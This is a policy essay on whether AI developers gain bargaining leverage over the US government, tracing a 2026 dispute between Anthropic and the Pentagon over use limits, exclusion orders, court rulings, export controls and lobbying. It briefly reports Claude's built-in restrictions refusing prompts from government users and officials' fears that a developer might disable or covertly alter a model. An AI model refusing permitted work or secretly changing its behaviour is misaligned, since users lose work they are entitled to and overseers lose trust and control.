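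Tillipman's criticism applies to the Pentagon as well as to Anthropic. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days and to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military work. Congress had not voted on either instruction. Tillipman told Axios that regulating by contract gives the negotiating agency great power, because its deal in effect becomes the whole administration's policy. Other agencies then look for exceptions.

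Contract terms can also protect less than they seem to. Under OpenAI's new wording, its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. Tillipman points out that the word "intentionally" might exempt information about Americans that turns up during a broader task. Because the limits refer to existing law, the government is also the first to decide what they mean. If OpenAI disagreed, it would probably get a ruling only months or years after the disputed use.

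A developer's rights also depend on the type of contract. Anthropic's 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form that falls outside the main federal contracting rules, so the developer has only the rights and remedies it negotiated. The military also uses Claude through Palantir's software, where Anthropic's agreement with Palantir may govern what Anthropic can forbid.

Technical controls might be a stronger check, since they can block a use before it happens. OpenAI says it runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud and monitors them itself. Yet Hegseth's order implies that the Pentagon would treat a blocked request as a defect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

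Even a complete withdrawal may fail. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement. This undermines the claim that a supplier can withhold its help at once, because the more a government depends on a model, the more reason it has to take it by force of law.

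### Putting the limits into law

A statute would bind every supplier, so no developer would lose business to a less scrupulous rival. In the earlier bargaining example, a statutory limit that reduced the value of both models by 20 would leave the developer's profit at 25, whereas a limit it imposed alone would cut that profit to 15. With a statute, the government would not have to rely on the developer's goodwill, but the developer would still have as much leverage to win favors as before.

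Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the shortest of the 2026 proposals. Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would forbid the Defense Department to use AI in three ways:

- to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon;
- to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an individualized legal basis, "regardless of the origin of the data used";
- to employ lethal force through autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment and supervision.

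The bill's language on the origin of data would cover the purchased records that worried Amodei. The defense secretary could waive only the third ban, for up to a year at a time. He would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required it and that the weapon was no more likely to make mistakes than trained human operators. The bill would not restrict the FBI or other civilian agencies. The bill tracker wtfvote.us lists no action since the Senate sent the bill to the Armed Services Committee on March 17.

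Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a broader bill in June. It would bar most fully autonomous weapons and require senior officials to approve high-risk uses of AI, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. No other senator had joined her at the time, and she planned to offer parts of the bill as amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, Defense One reported in *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). Congress passes that act every year, so it is the most likely route for any of these limits.

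On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a version of the act for fiscal year 2027 that contains several of them. It would ban the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way for people to stop them, and records of how they chose their targets. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a Democratic bill. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. The two parties thus agreed more readily on weapons than on surveillance, which was the subject of Amodei's complaint about outdated law.

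The House committee's version would require less. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, and the new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Congress had still not finished the act on November 13 (Ruebner, 2026, *Congress Might Sneakily Use Lame Duck*), so the final text could differ from both versions.

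The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, mostly requires reports and procedures. The department must tell Congress within 30 days of waiving its own directive on autonomous weapons. It has until June 2027 to design a standard way of assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that developers release new frontier models many times a year. They also note that President Trump ordered a revision of the autonomous weapons directive in June 2026. An administration can change or drop a limit that exists only in a directive.

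The government could use standard procurement terms to apply the same limits to every supplier without waiting for Congress. So far it has moved in the other direction. The General Services Administration, which manages much of the buying for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause that would extend the "any lawful" standard to their contracts, Tillipman reports. Under the proposal, which was still a draft in March 2026, an AI system could not refuse to produce data or analysis because of its supplier's policies. A later administration could add use limits to the clause, but its successor could remove them just as easily.

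## Why others doubt that companies have this leverage

There are two reasons to doubt that AI companies gain much leverage by holding out against a government. First, a state can punish a supplier that refuses it, so the company may be the weaker side, although people arguing over who should set the limits assume that it can hold out. Second, AI companies may win favors by lobbying, as other industries do, or because officials already wanted the same policies, so a company could do well in Congress even if it lost every dispute with the Pentagon.

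### A penalty for refusing

The earlier bargaining example assumed that the state does nothing to a company that refuses to serve it. The developer's model was worth 100 to the state and the best substitute 40, and serving the state cost the developer 10. Splitting the gain equally gave the developer 35.

If the state can, at no cost to itself, impose a penalty of 30 on a developer that refuses, then walking away leaves the developer with a loss of 30 instead of nothing. The price therefore falls from 35 to 20, although the model and its rivals are as good as before. At 20, both sides are 40 better off than without a deal, since the developer makes a profit of 10 instead of losing 30, and the state keeps 80 instead of the 40 it would get from the substitute. In general, the price falls by half the penalty.

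The threat also reduces the profit a developer can make while holding to its principles. In the original example, a developer that insisted on a use limit costing the state 20 could still earn a profit of 15. With the penalty, its price drops to 10, which only covers its costs. A strong substitute lowers the price further. If the substitute is worth 80, an equal split gives the developer a price of zero, and it would accept a loss of 10 to avoid losing 30.

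These results assume that the penalty costs the state nothing. If imposing it cost the state 10, the price would be 25, and if it cost the state as much as it hurt the developer, the price would go back to 35. Even these prices assume that officials would carry out a threat that harmed them too. If the developer thinks they wouldn't, it can ignore the threat. If the developer sees an even chance that a judge will cancel the penalty before it does any harm, it will treat a penalty of 30 as 15, and the price will be 27.5.

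### The state's tools and their limits

A government's simplest response to a refusal is to buy from a rival, which requires no special legal power. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's lawsuits, treats the Defense Department's freedom to choose its AI supplier as undisputed. But the example already includes buying elsewhere as the state's outside option. A government can improve that option by keeping several developers under contract, as the department did in 2025.

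The government can go further and exclude a company from its supply chain. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, lets the defense secretary and the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force keep a supplier out of contracts and subcontracts for national security systems. The secretary must first state in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify Congress. The law covers only the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. If the secretary limits disclosure of the reasons, the company cannot challenge the decision in a bid protest.

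Congress loosened the procedure in 2024. Before then, the secretary needed a joint recommendation from the department's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. Now the secretary only has to consult "procurement or other relevant officials".

The statute's reach is still narrow. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, a law firm's note to contractors, that the statute covers only products and services bound for the Pentagon. A secretary therefore can't use it to bar contractors from all business with a company, though they thought he might enforce such a ban informally. The California court ruled in August 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had used the statute unlawfully against Anthropic, which did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

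The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader than section 3252 because it covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains. To exclude a supplier, an agency head must make a written finding much like the one in section 3252. The U.S. Code also gives the supplier notice and 30 days to object, but in an urgent case the agency can act first and give notice afterward. The supplier then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review the exclusion.

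That court upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the act in September 2026. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any hostile motive. It read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. If that reading stands, an agency can threaten to exclude any developer with use limits in an ordinary dispute over contract terms.

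Even a company that eventually wins in court may lose months of business. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while the case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. But exclusion also hurts the government, because the agency loses the model. It is a much stronger threat against a company that sells a lot to defense contractors than against one that could do without government customers.

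The Defense Production Act of 1950, by contrast, lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defense and fill them before other orders. Mortlock and colleagues wrote that it could in theory let the president compel the use of Claude on the government's terms. In the example, the developer could then no longer walk away, and the state would have little reason to offer it a share of the gain.

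The act's regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, so the government would have to argue that a model without its usual limits is the same product as one with them. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that experts warn nobody has tried such powers on a frontier model. The act also expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The government can't easily make engineers work hard on the next model, even though it can order a company to deliver an existing one.

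A government weakens its own case when it threatens both to exclude a company and to compel its cooperation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that invoking the Defense Production Act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security, the opposite of a threat to it.

The act can also reward companies. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the law as a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties have used to subsidize favored industries. A developer threatened with the act might therefore also hope to receive money under it.

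Export controls can hurt a developer without affecting its government contracts. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company provides certain technology to foreign customers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from the usual judicial review, so a company has fewer ways to fight them than to fight exclusion from government contracts. But the controls can't force a developer to serve the army. They also push foreign customers toward other suppliers, including Chinese ones, which would hurt an administration that wants the world to run on American AI.

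All of these tools have more drawbacks for the government than the penalty in the example, but a threat can work as long as the company fears it more than officials do. The US government is therefore probably in the stronger bargaining position against a developer that depends on its contracts or on foreign sales. Most other governments are not, since they can only fine an American developer or restrict its access to the local market.

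### What the lobbying figures show

The other reason for doubt is that AI companies lobby Washington as every large industry does. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

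Anthropic and OpenAI started from low levels of lobbying spending. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, a record for each (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). In the second quarter they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026), bringing Anthropic's total for the first half of the year above the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025.

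Older technology companies still spend far more on lobbying than newer ones. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of 2026 and Microsoft about $5 million, according to Financial Times figures reported in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's spending at $5.9 million for the third quarter alone. In 2025 Meta spent $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

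Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, about one for every two members of Congress, Fortune (2026) reported. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, although this includes anyone who reported such work even once. Lobbying firms earned a record of almost $130 million from AI that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. These figures exclude election spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and their backers gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms.

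Lobbying on this scale could explain many favors without leverage, though spending totals are weak evidence of what the money bought. The Project On Government Oversight links the increase in spending to bipartisan criticism of AI and the prospect of regulation, with at least 99 AI bills before Congress. If that is right, companies spend more when they are in danger of losing policy fights. Some companies also favor more oversight.

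Lobbying filings list the subjects a company lobbied on, but not any bargains it made. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, and that its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. If the Commerce Department later tightened controls on chip exports, the filing would not show whether officials agreed with Anthropic's arguments or feared losing access to its models.

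Comparing companies is more useful. If favors followed lobbying budgets, Meta and Google should win many more of them than Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Research on the industry's influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The experts included a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were in the United States, with a few from the European Union and Britain. None worked at the time for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a table of ways companies might try to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

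| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials see | 9 |
| Status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Only four experts thought donations and gifts were already an important channel of influence. Most worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or no rules, and only three discussed companies using policy to hold back competitors. One former congressional staffer said companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else in the room. This supports Culpepper's view that business does best on issues that get little public attention.

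Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US AI policy. Wei and colleagues defined capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so successful lobbying alone would not count.

The study is weaker evidence against leverage than it first appears. It lists private threats among the ways a company can influence policy, but leaves them out of its discussion as less relevant to the United States. A threat to withhold cooperation would probably count as one. The interviews also took place before the Defense Department made its large awards to frontier developers, when the government had less reason to fear losing any one model. And the interviewees did describe companies using an argument related to leverage, telling officials that AI developers had a special economic or political role too important for regulators to interfere with.

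News coverage suggests a similar range of tactics. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a search of articles published around major AI events. The search found 27 patterns of corporate capture, including methods familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries. But a search like this can't measure how often the tactics worked, only which ones reporters noticed.

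Companies might also gain leverage through the information they submit when agencies ask for public comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies, keeping 2,664 after removing very short comments, duplicates and unreadable files. They used a language model to find the evidence each comment cited, checked the model's accuracy against a sample they had labeled by hand, and compared types of commenters, controlling for comment length.

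Businesses cited less technical evidence in their comments than other organizations did, the opposite of what one would expect if they were overwhelming regulators with it. Governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses relied mostly on websites. More than half of the organizations cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies.

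Tran and colleagues concluded that industry probably does not capture regulators through public comments alone. They could not tell whether any of this evidence changed an official's mind, partly because many of the proceedings had not produced a rule. Their category of businesses also included many companies that are not frontier developers. A company that has an agency's attention in private has no need to put its best arguments in a public comment.

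Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review is divided. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence over final rules. Alexander Love, who studied 854 federal rules, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from wealthy groups that they then rejected, perhaps to protect their rules in court. Tran and colleagues also repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching what a group wanted does not prove that the group captured the regulator.

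### When officials already agree

Carpenter's warning applies especially to AI, because many officials think the United States is in a race with China. An official who believes this may want faster permits for data centers or fewer state rules whether or not any company asks. Within days of taking office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order that made American "dominance" in AI official policy. The companies' submissions on his AI strategy and the Defense Department's four awards came later. A favor that simply carries out a policy announced before the company had any leverage is poor evidence of leverage.

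However, companies may have helped create this belief. Wei and colleagues heard in early 2024 that companies regularly told policymakers the country must avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an "arms race" with China. If officials agreed partly because of this, the industry influenced the policy through persuasion, which would have required officials to trust its account of the technology but not to depend on its models.

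Wanting to beat China also leaves most details of AI policy undecided. The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted to stay ahead, yet they disagreed about limiting chip exports to most countries. The rivalry can explain why a government helps AI companies in general, but it cannot by itself explain why one developer gets a license that its competitor does not, or why a bill contains an exemption that fits a single company.

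### Four questions for judging an episode

To tell leverage apart from these other explanations, each episode needs answers to four questions.

Whether a government needs a company depends on the best substitute officials could use in time. Officials' actions are better evidence of that need than their statements, since they may call a model irreplaceable to flatter its developer or worthless to gain a bargaining advantage. An agency that keeps using a model after its leaders have condemned the developer probably does need it. The need also has to exist when the company makes its request, because a unique model may have rivals within months.

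**Did the company tie cooperation to a request?** The clearest evidence is a message or draft contract that makes one depend on the other. A public warning that the company will leave also counts. Asking for a tax break while selling software to the army isn't evidence of a tie, because large companies make such requests all the time. Where a bargain may have been unspoken, the case for leverage depends on the answers to the other questions.

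To tell whether a company got what it asked for, one has to compare the final law or contract with its original request, which may have been for more than it expected to get. A committee's approval of a bill is not yet a favor. If the company loses the main vote but wins a small exemption, only the exemption counts as a favor.

**Would the government have granted it anyway?** This question is usually the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe what officials would have done if the company hadn't used its leverage. Two things that help are knowing what officials wanted before the company asked, and whether companies they could easily replace got the same thing. In the earlier example, suppose the garage owner gets her building permit after threatening to stop repairing the school buses. She probably didn't need the threat if the town had approved three similar permits that year for businesses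 that didn't repair the buses, but she probably did if it had turned all three down.

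## Whether being hard to replace protected Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the closest thing so far to a test of whether being hard to replace protects a company, because the government's need for Anthropic's models changed while the company's main demands did not. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. By May the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and belongs to the Defense Department, reportedly had no other supplier whose newest model it could run. Anthropic apparently got better terms in May than in February, as we would expect if being hard to replace helps, but in June the government put export controls on its best models.

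### From a $200 million award to an ultimatum

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the August 2026 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The department's security agency gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The July 2025 award was worth up to $200 million over two years. A month later Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

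Anthropic's terms for military users already forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and officials had not treated either limit as a security risk. The terms allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the limits and could not see how the department used the model.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's platforms. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email. Michael later declared that Anthropic's leaders had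 said at a December 4 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get permission for an exception. That would have given the company a say in individual operations, which Amodei said publicly he did not want.

Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier, and so gave up much of Anthropic's leverage. The department needed months to replace Claude, so Anthropic could have threatened to leave without helping and demanded major concessions to stay.

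On February 24 Hegseth told Amodei in person that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

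### The break and its price

Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3.

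Trump wrote that the government didn't need Claude, but he gave the Defense Department and other agencies that used it six months to stop, and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful in the meantime. How fast each agency stopped is a rough measure of how much it depended on Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon's chief information officer allowed up to 180 days. Some of that time would have gone to the security tests that every new model on a military network has to pass. But if officials could easily have managed without Claude, they had little reason to keep it for half a year after calling its maker hostile.

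Michael's conduct suggests that he still wanted the model. On March 2 he wrote the four-page memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On March 4, the day after the designation, he told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here". Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, thought the record plausibly showed that officials would have made a quiet deal once they had punished the company publicly.

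The punishment threatened Anthropic with losses far larger than the contract at stake. Anthropic told the court that if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, had switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration project. Anthropic had an incentive to exaggerate the harm, but the government offered no evidence against its estimates. The contract at stake was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so the threatened loss would have exceeded it even if Anthropic had overstated the damage several times over.

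In the earlier bargaining example, a threatened penalty lowered the developer's price and wiped out its profit on any contract with a costly use limit. Anthropic still refused to drop its limits, perhaps because it cared more about them than the money, or because it expected a judge to step in before the worst of the damage. Judge Lin suspended the measures on March 26, four weeks after the president's order. But Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and that exclusion stayed in force.

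### Mythos and the shortage of chips

On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model especially good at finding weaknesses in software, and a program to use it for cyber defense. Agencies that defend government networks would want such a model, and agencies that break into foreign networks would want it at least as much. Anthropic had briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos. It later gave government partners access and committed what the California ruling describes as substantial resources to securing critical software, free of charge to national security customers.

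On April 17 Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They discussed the government's use of Mythos and Anthropic's wider plans and security practices, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The NSA was already using the model. On April 29 Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) described draft guidance that would let agencies get around the designation. One source called it a way to "save face and bring em back in".

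The *New York Times* gave the fullest account of why the White House changed course. It reported on May 23 that the intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the newest models from OpenAI and other developers needed. Mythos ran on older chips that the NSA already had. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which carried the same account that day, explains that data centers for Grace Blackwell chips need enormous amounts of electricity and special liquid cooling. Spy agencies cannot solve the shortage by renting space in ordinary commercial data centers, because their most sensitive work has to stay on classified networks.

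Wiles therefore authorized the NSA to keep using Anthropic's model, the Times reported, and the two sides were finalizing a classified contract. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, the reported draft barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the "any lawful use" clause that had ended the earlier talks. The White House reportedly wanted to use the draft as a template for contracts with other companies.

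Nearly everything publicly known about this contract comes from that one report and the unnamed officials it cites. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* and the South Korean outlet Digital Today repeated the Times story without independently confirming it. Axios had separately reported the NSA's use of Mythos a month earlier, and Lin's ruling mentions similar news reports, so that use is better established than the contract's terms, which were still a draft in May.

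If the report is right, the NSA depended on Mythos as much because of the agency's own hardware as because of the model's quality. OpenAI may have had an equally good model, but the NSA could not run it on the chips it had. Anthropic's advantage would therefore shrink as new chips arrived, even if rivals' models did not improve.

The two negotiations fit the bargaining example, in which a developer could profitably insist on a costly use limit only while the state had no strong substitute. In February the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, a willing rival, but in May the NSA mostly could not run the models of the rival available to it. Officials did not need to become more sympathetic to Anthropic's principles to accept them in May.

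The limits may also have restricted the NSA less. It collects foreign intelligence, does not fire weapons, and already works under legal restrictions on spying on Americans. A promise to keep Americans' data out of Mythos would still restrict it, because it picks up many Americans' messages while listening to foreigners, but probably less than a general rule would restrict the whole Defense Department. Some of the improvement in Anthropic's terms could therefore have come from dealing with a different customer rather than from a stronger position.

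The White House's approval did not settle the matter inside the Defense Department. On June 3, eleven days after the Times report, Hegseth refused Anthropic's request to reconsider its exclusion. The president's staff wanted to keep a supplier that the defense secretary wanted to drop, while an agency within his own department was using its product. Anthropic did best with the customer that had the fewest good alternatives.

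Anthropic's working relationship with the NSA had meanwhile become close. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Anthropic's terms for military users had always allowed offensive cyber work. Engineers who know an agency's systems also make their company harder to replace, and the company could later withdraw them without canceling a contract.

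### The government's counter-pressure

In mid-June the government, citing national security, imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's top models. Anthropic said it would disable both for all customers, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. Developers in India lost access overnight, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The Pentagon's exclusion had threatened Anthropic's sales to the government and its contractors, while the export order affected customers with no connection to either.

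The restrictions also hurt the government. Less than two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, which they had been using, as reported by DiMolfetta (2026) in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. They lost access because of the White House's limits, not because Anthropic had withdrawn the model to put pressure on anyone.

This has at least two possible explanations. Officials may have needed Mythos 5 less than the May report implied, since only parts of the agency lost it, or they may have needed it and still thought the restrictions worth the loss. Either way, the NSA's dependence did not protect Anthropic from another of the government's powers. The platforms Culpepper and Thelen describe could count on millions of users to complain if politicians interfered with a service, but Anthropic's users inside the NSA do classified work and can't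 easily complain in public.

A model that finds software weaknesses is an obvious candidate for export controls, whoever makes it, and only weeks before the export order, the White House had been arranging to keep Anthropic as a supplier. The order was therefore not necessarily a punishment for the Pentagon dispute, but it still gave officials leverage. If Anthropic had to promise anything to get the controls eased, the government won a concession, and the company's position was weaker than its success with the NSA suggests.

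The administration also worked to become less dependent on its suppliers. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or changing a model that soldiers rely on. A developer can still decline to sign a new contract, but it can no longer lawfully threaten to weaken or switch off a model in military use.

The government also sought more computing capacity, which would help the NSA run any developer's model and so bargain with all of them. The White House approved a request for $9 billion, partly for data centers that could house the new Nvidia chips, and moved another $800 million from other purposes to buy computing capacity sooner. The $9 billion, which needed Congress's approval, is 45 times the ceiling of Anthropic's 2025 award. However, the government wanted the capacity for many reasons, and Anthropic's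 own later models could run on it.

The Pentagon meanwhile kept replacing Claude. In September its chief technology officer said it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. The Pentagon had roughly kept to the 180-day schedule set in early March. The 90 percent figure measures how much work was moved and doesn't show that the replacements did it as well. But it suggests that Claude was indispensable to the Pentagon for only about half a year, and that Anthropic's threat to walk away gave it less leverage each month.

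### Two courts, two accounts of the same refusal

Anthropic challenged the two exclusions in separate courts because different laws governed them. Lin decided the California case on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit decided the other on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the two-judge majority in the D.C. Circuit, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
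|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | The section 3252 designation, the president's order and the ban on contractors' dealings | The exclusion under the 2018 act |
| Why officials acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing them in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether Anthropic posed the kind of risk the law covers | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Urgency justified it, and any error did no harm |
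| Outcome | Anthropic won most of its claims | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

Much of the argument was about whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. Michael's memo had warned that the company might disable the model or change its behavior during combat. Anthropic's witnesses explained that it hands over a finished model, which then stays the same. The company cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The department and outside cloud providers test any new version before it replaces the old one. By the summer the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use, and argued instead that a future version might arrive with hidden changes.

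A developer can cut a customer off in minutes if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but not if it runs on a classified military network. There, the developer's leverage is that it can withhold the next version or train it differently, which matters because an old model soon falls behind. The appeals court identified the same risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of the opinion, quotes the majority as saying that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

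The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had looked at one such incident from 2025, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly, and the company had worked with the government to fix the problem.

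The Pentagon seems to have worried more about another incident, in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to the use. Nobody had made a threat, but a customer that depends on a supplier may take a question as one, and the Pentagon then used this question as a reason to drop Anthropic.

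The judges' disagreement over motive affects whether other developers have reason to keep their disputes with the government private. If Lin is right, officials could tolerate a refusal in private emails and punished Anthropic for arguing in public. Other developers would then have good reason to bargain quietly, where voters cannot see what either side gives up. If Katsas is right, the department acted because Anthropic would not accept a contract term, and keeping quiet would not have protected the company.

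Both rulings stand for now, because they rest on different statutes. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, but contractors can deal with Anthropic on other business. The agencies Lin's ruling covers cannot enforce the president's ban, though the ruling does not require anyone to buy Claude.

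In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the government, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, and had also filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeals case. His argument is strongest for models that the military cannot quickly replace. It is weaker as a defense of banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, because the ban did nothing to make military systems more reliable.

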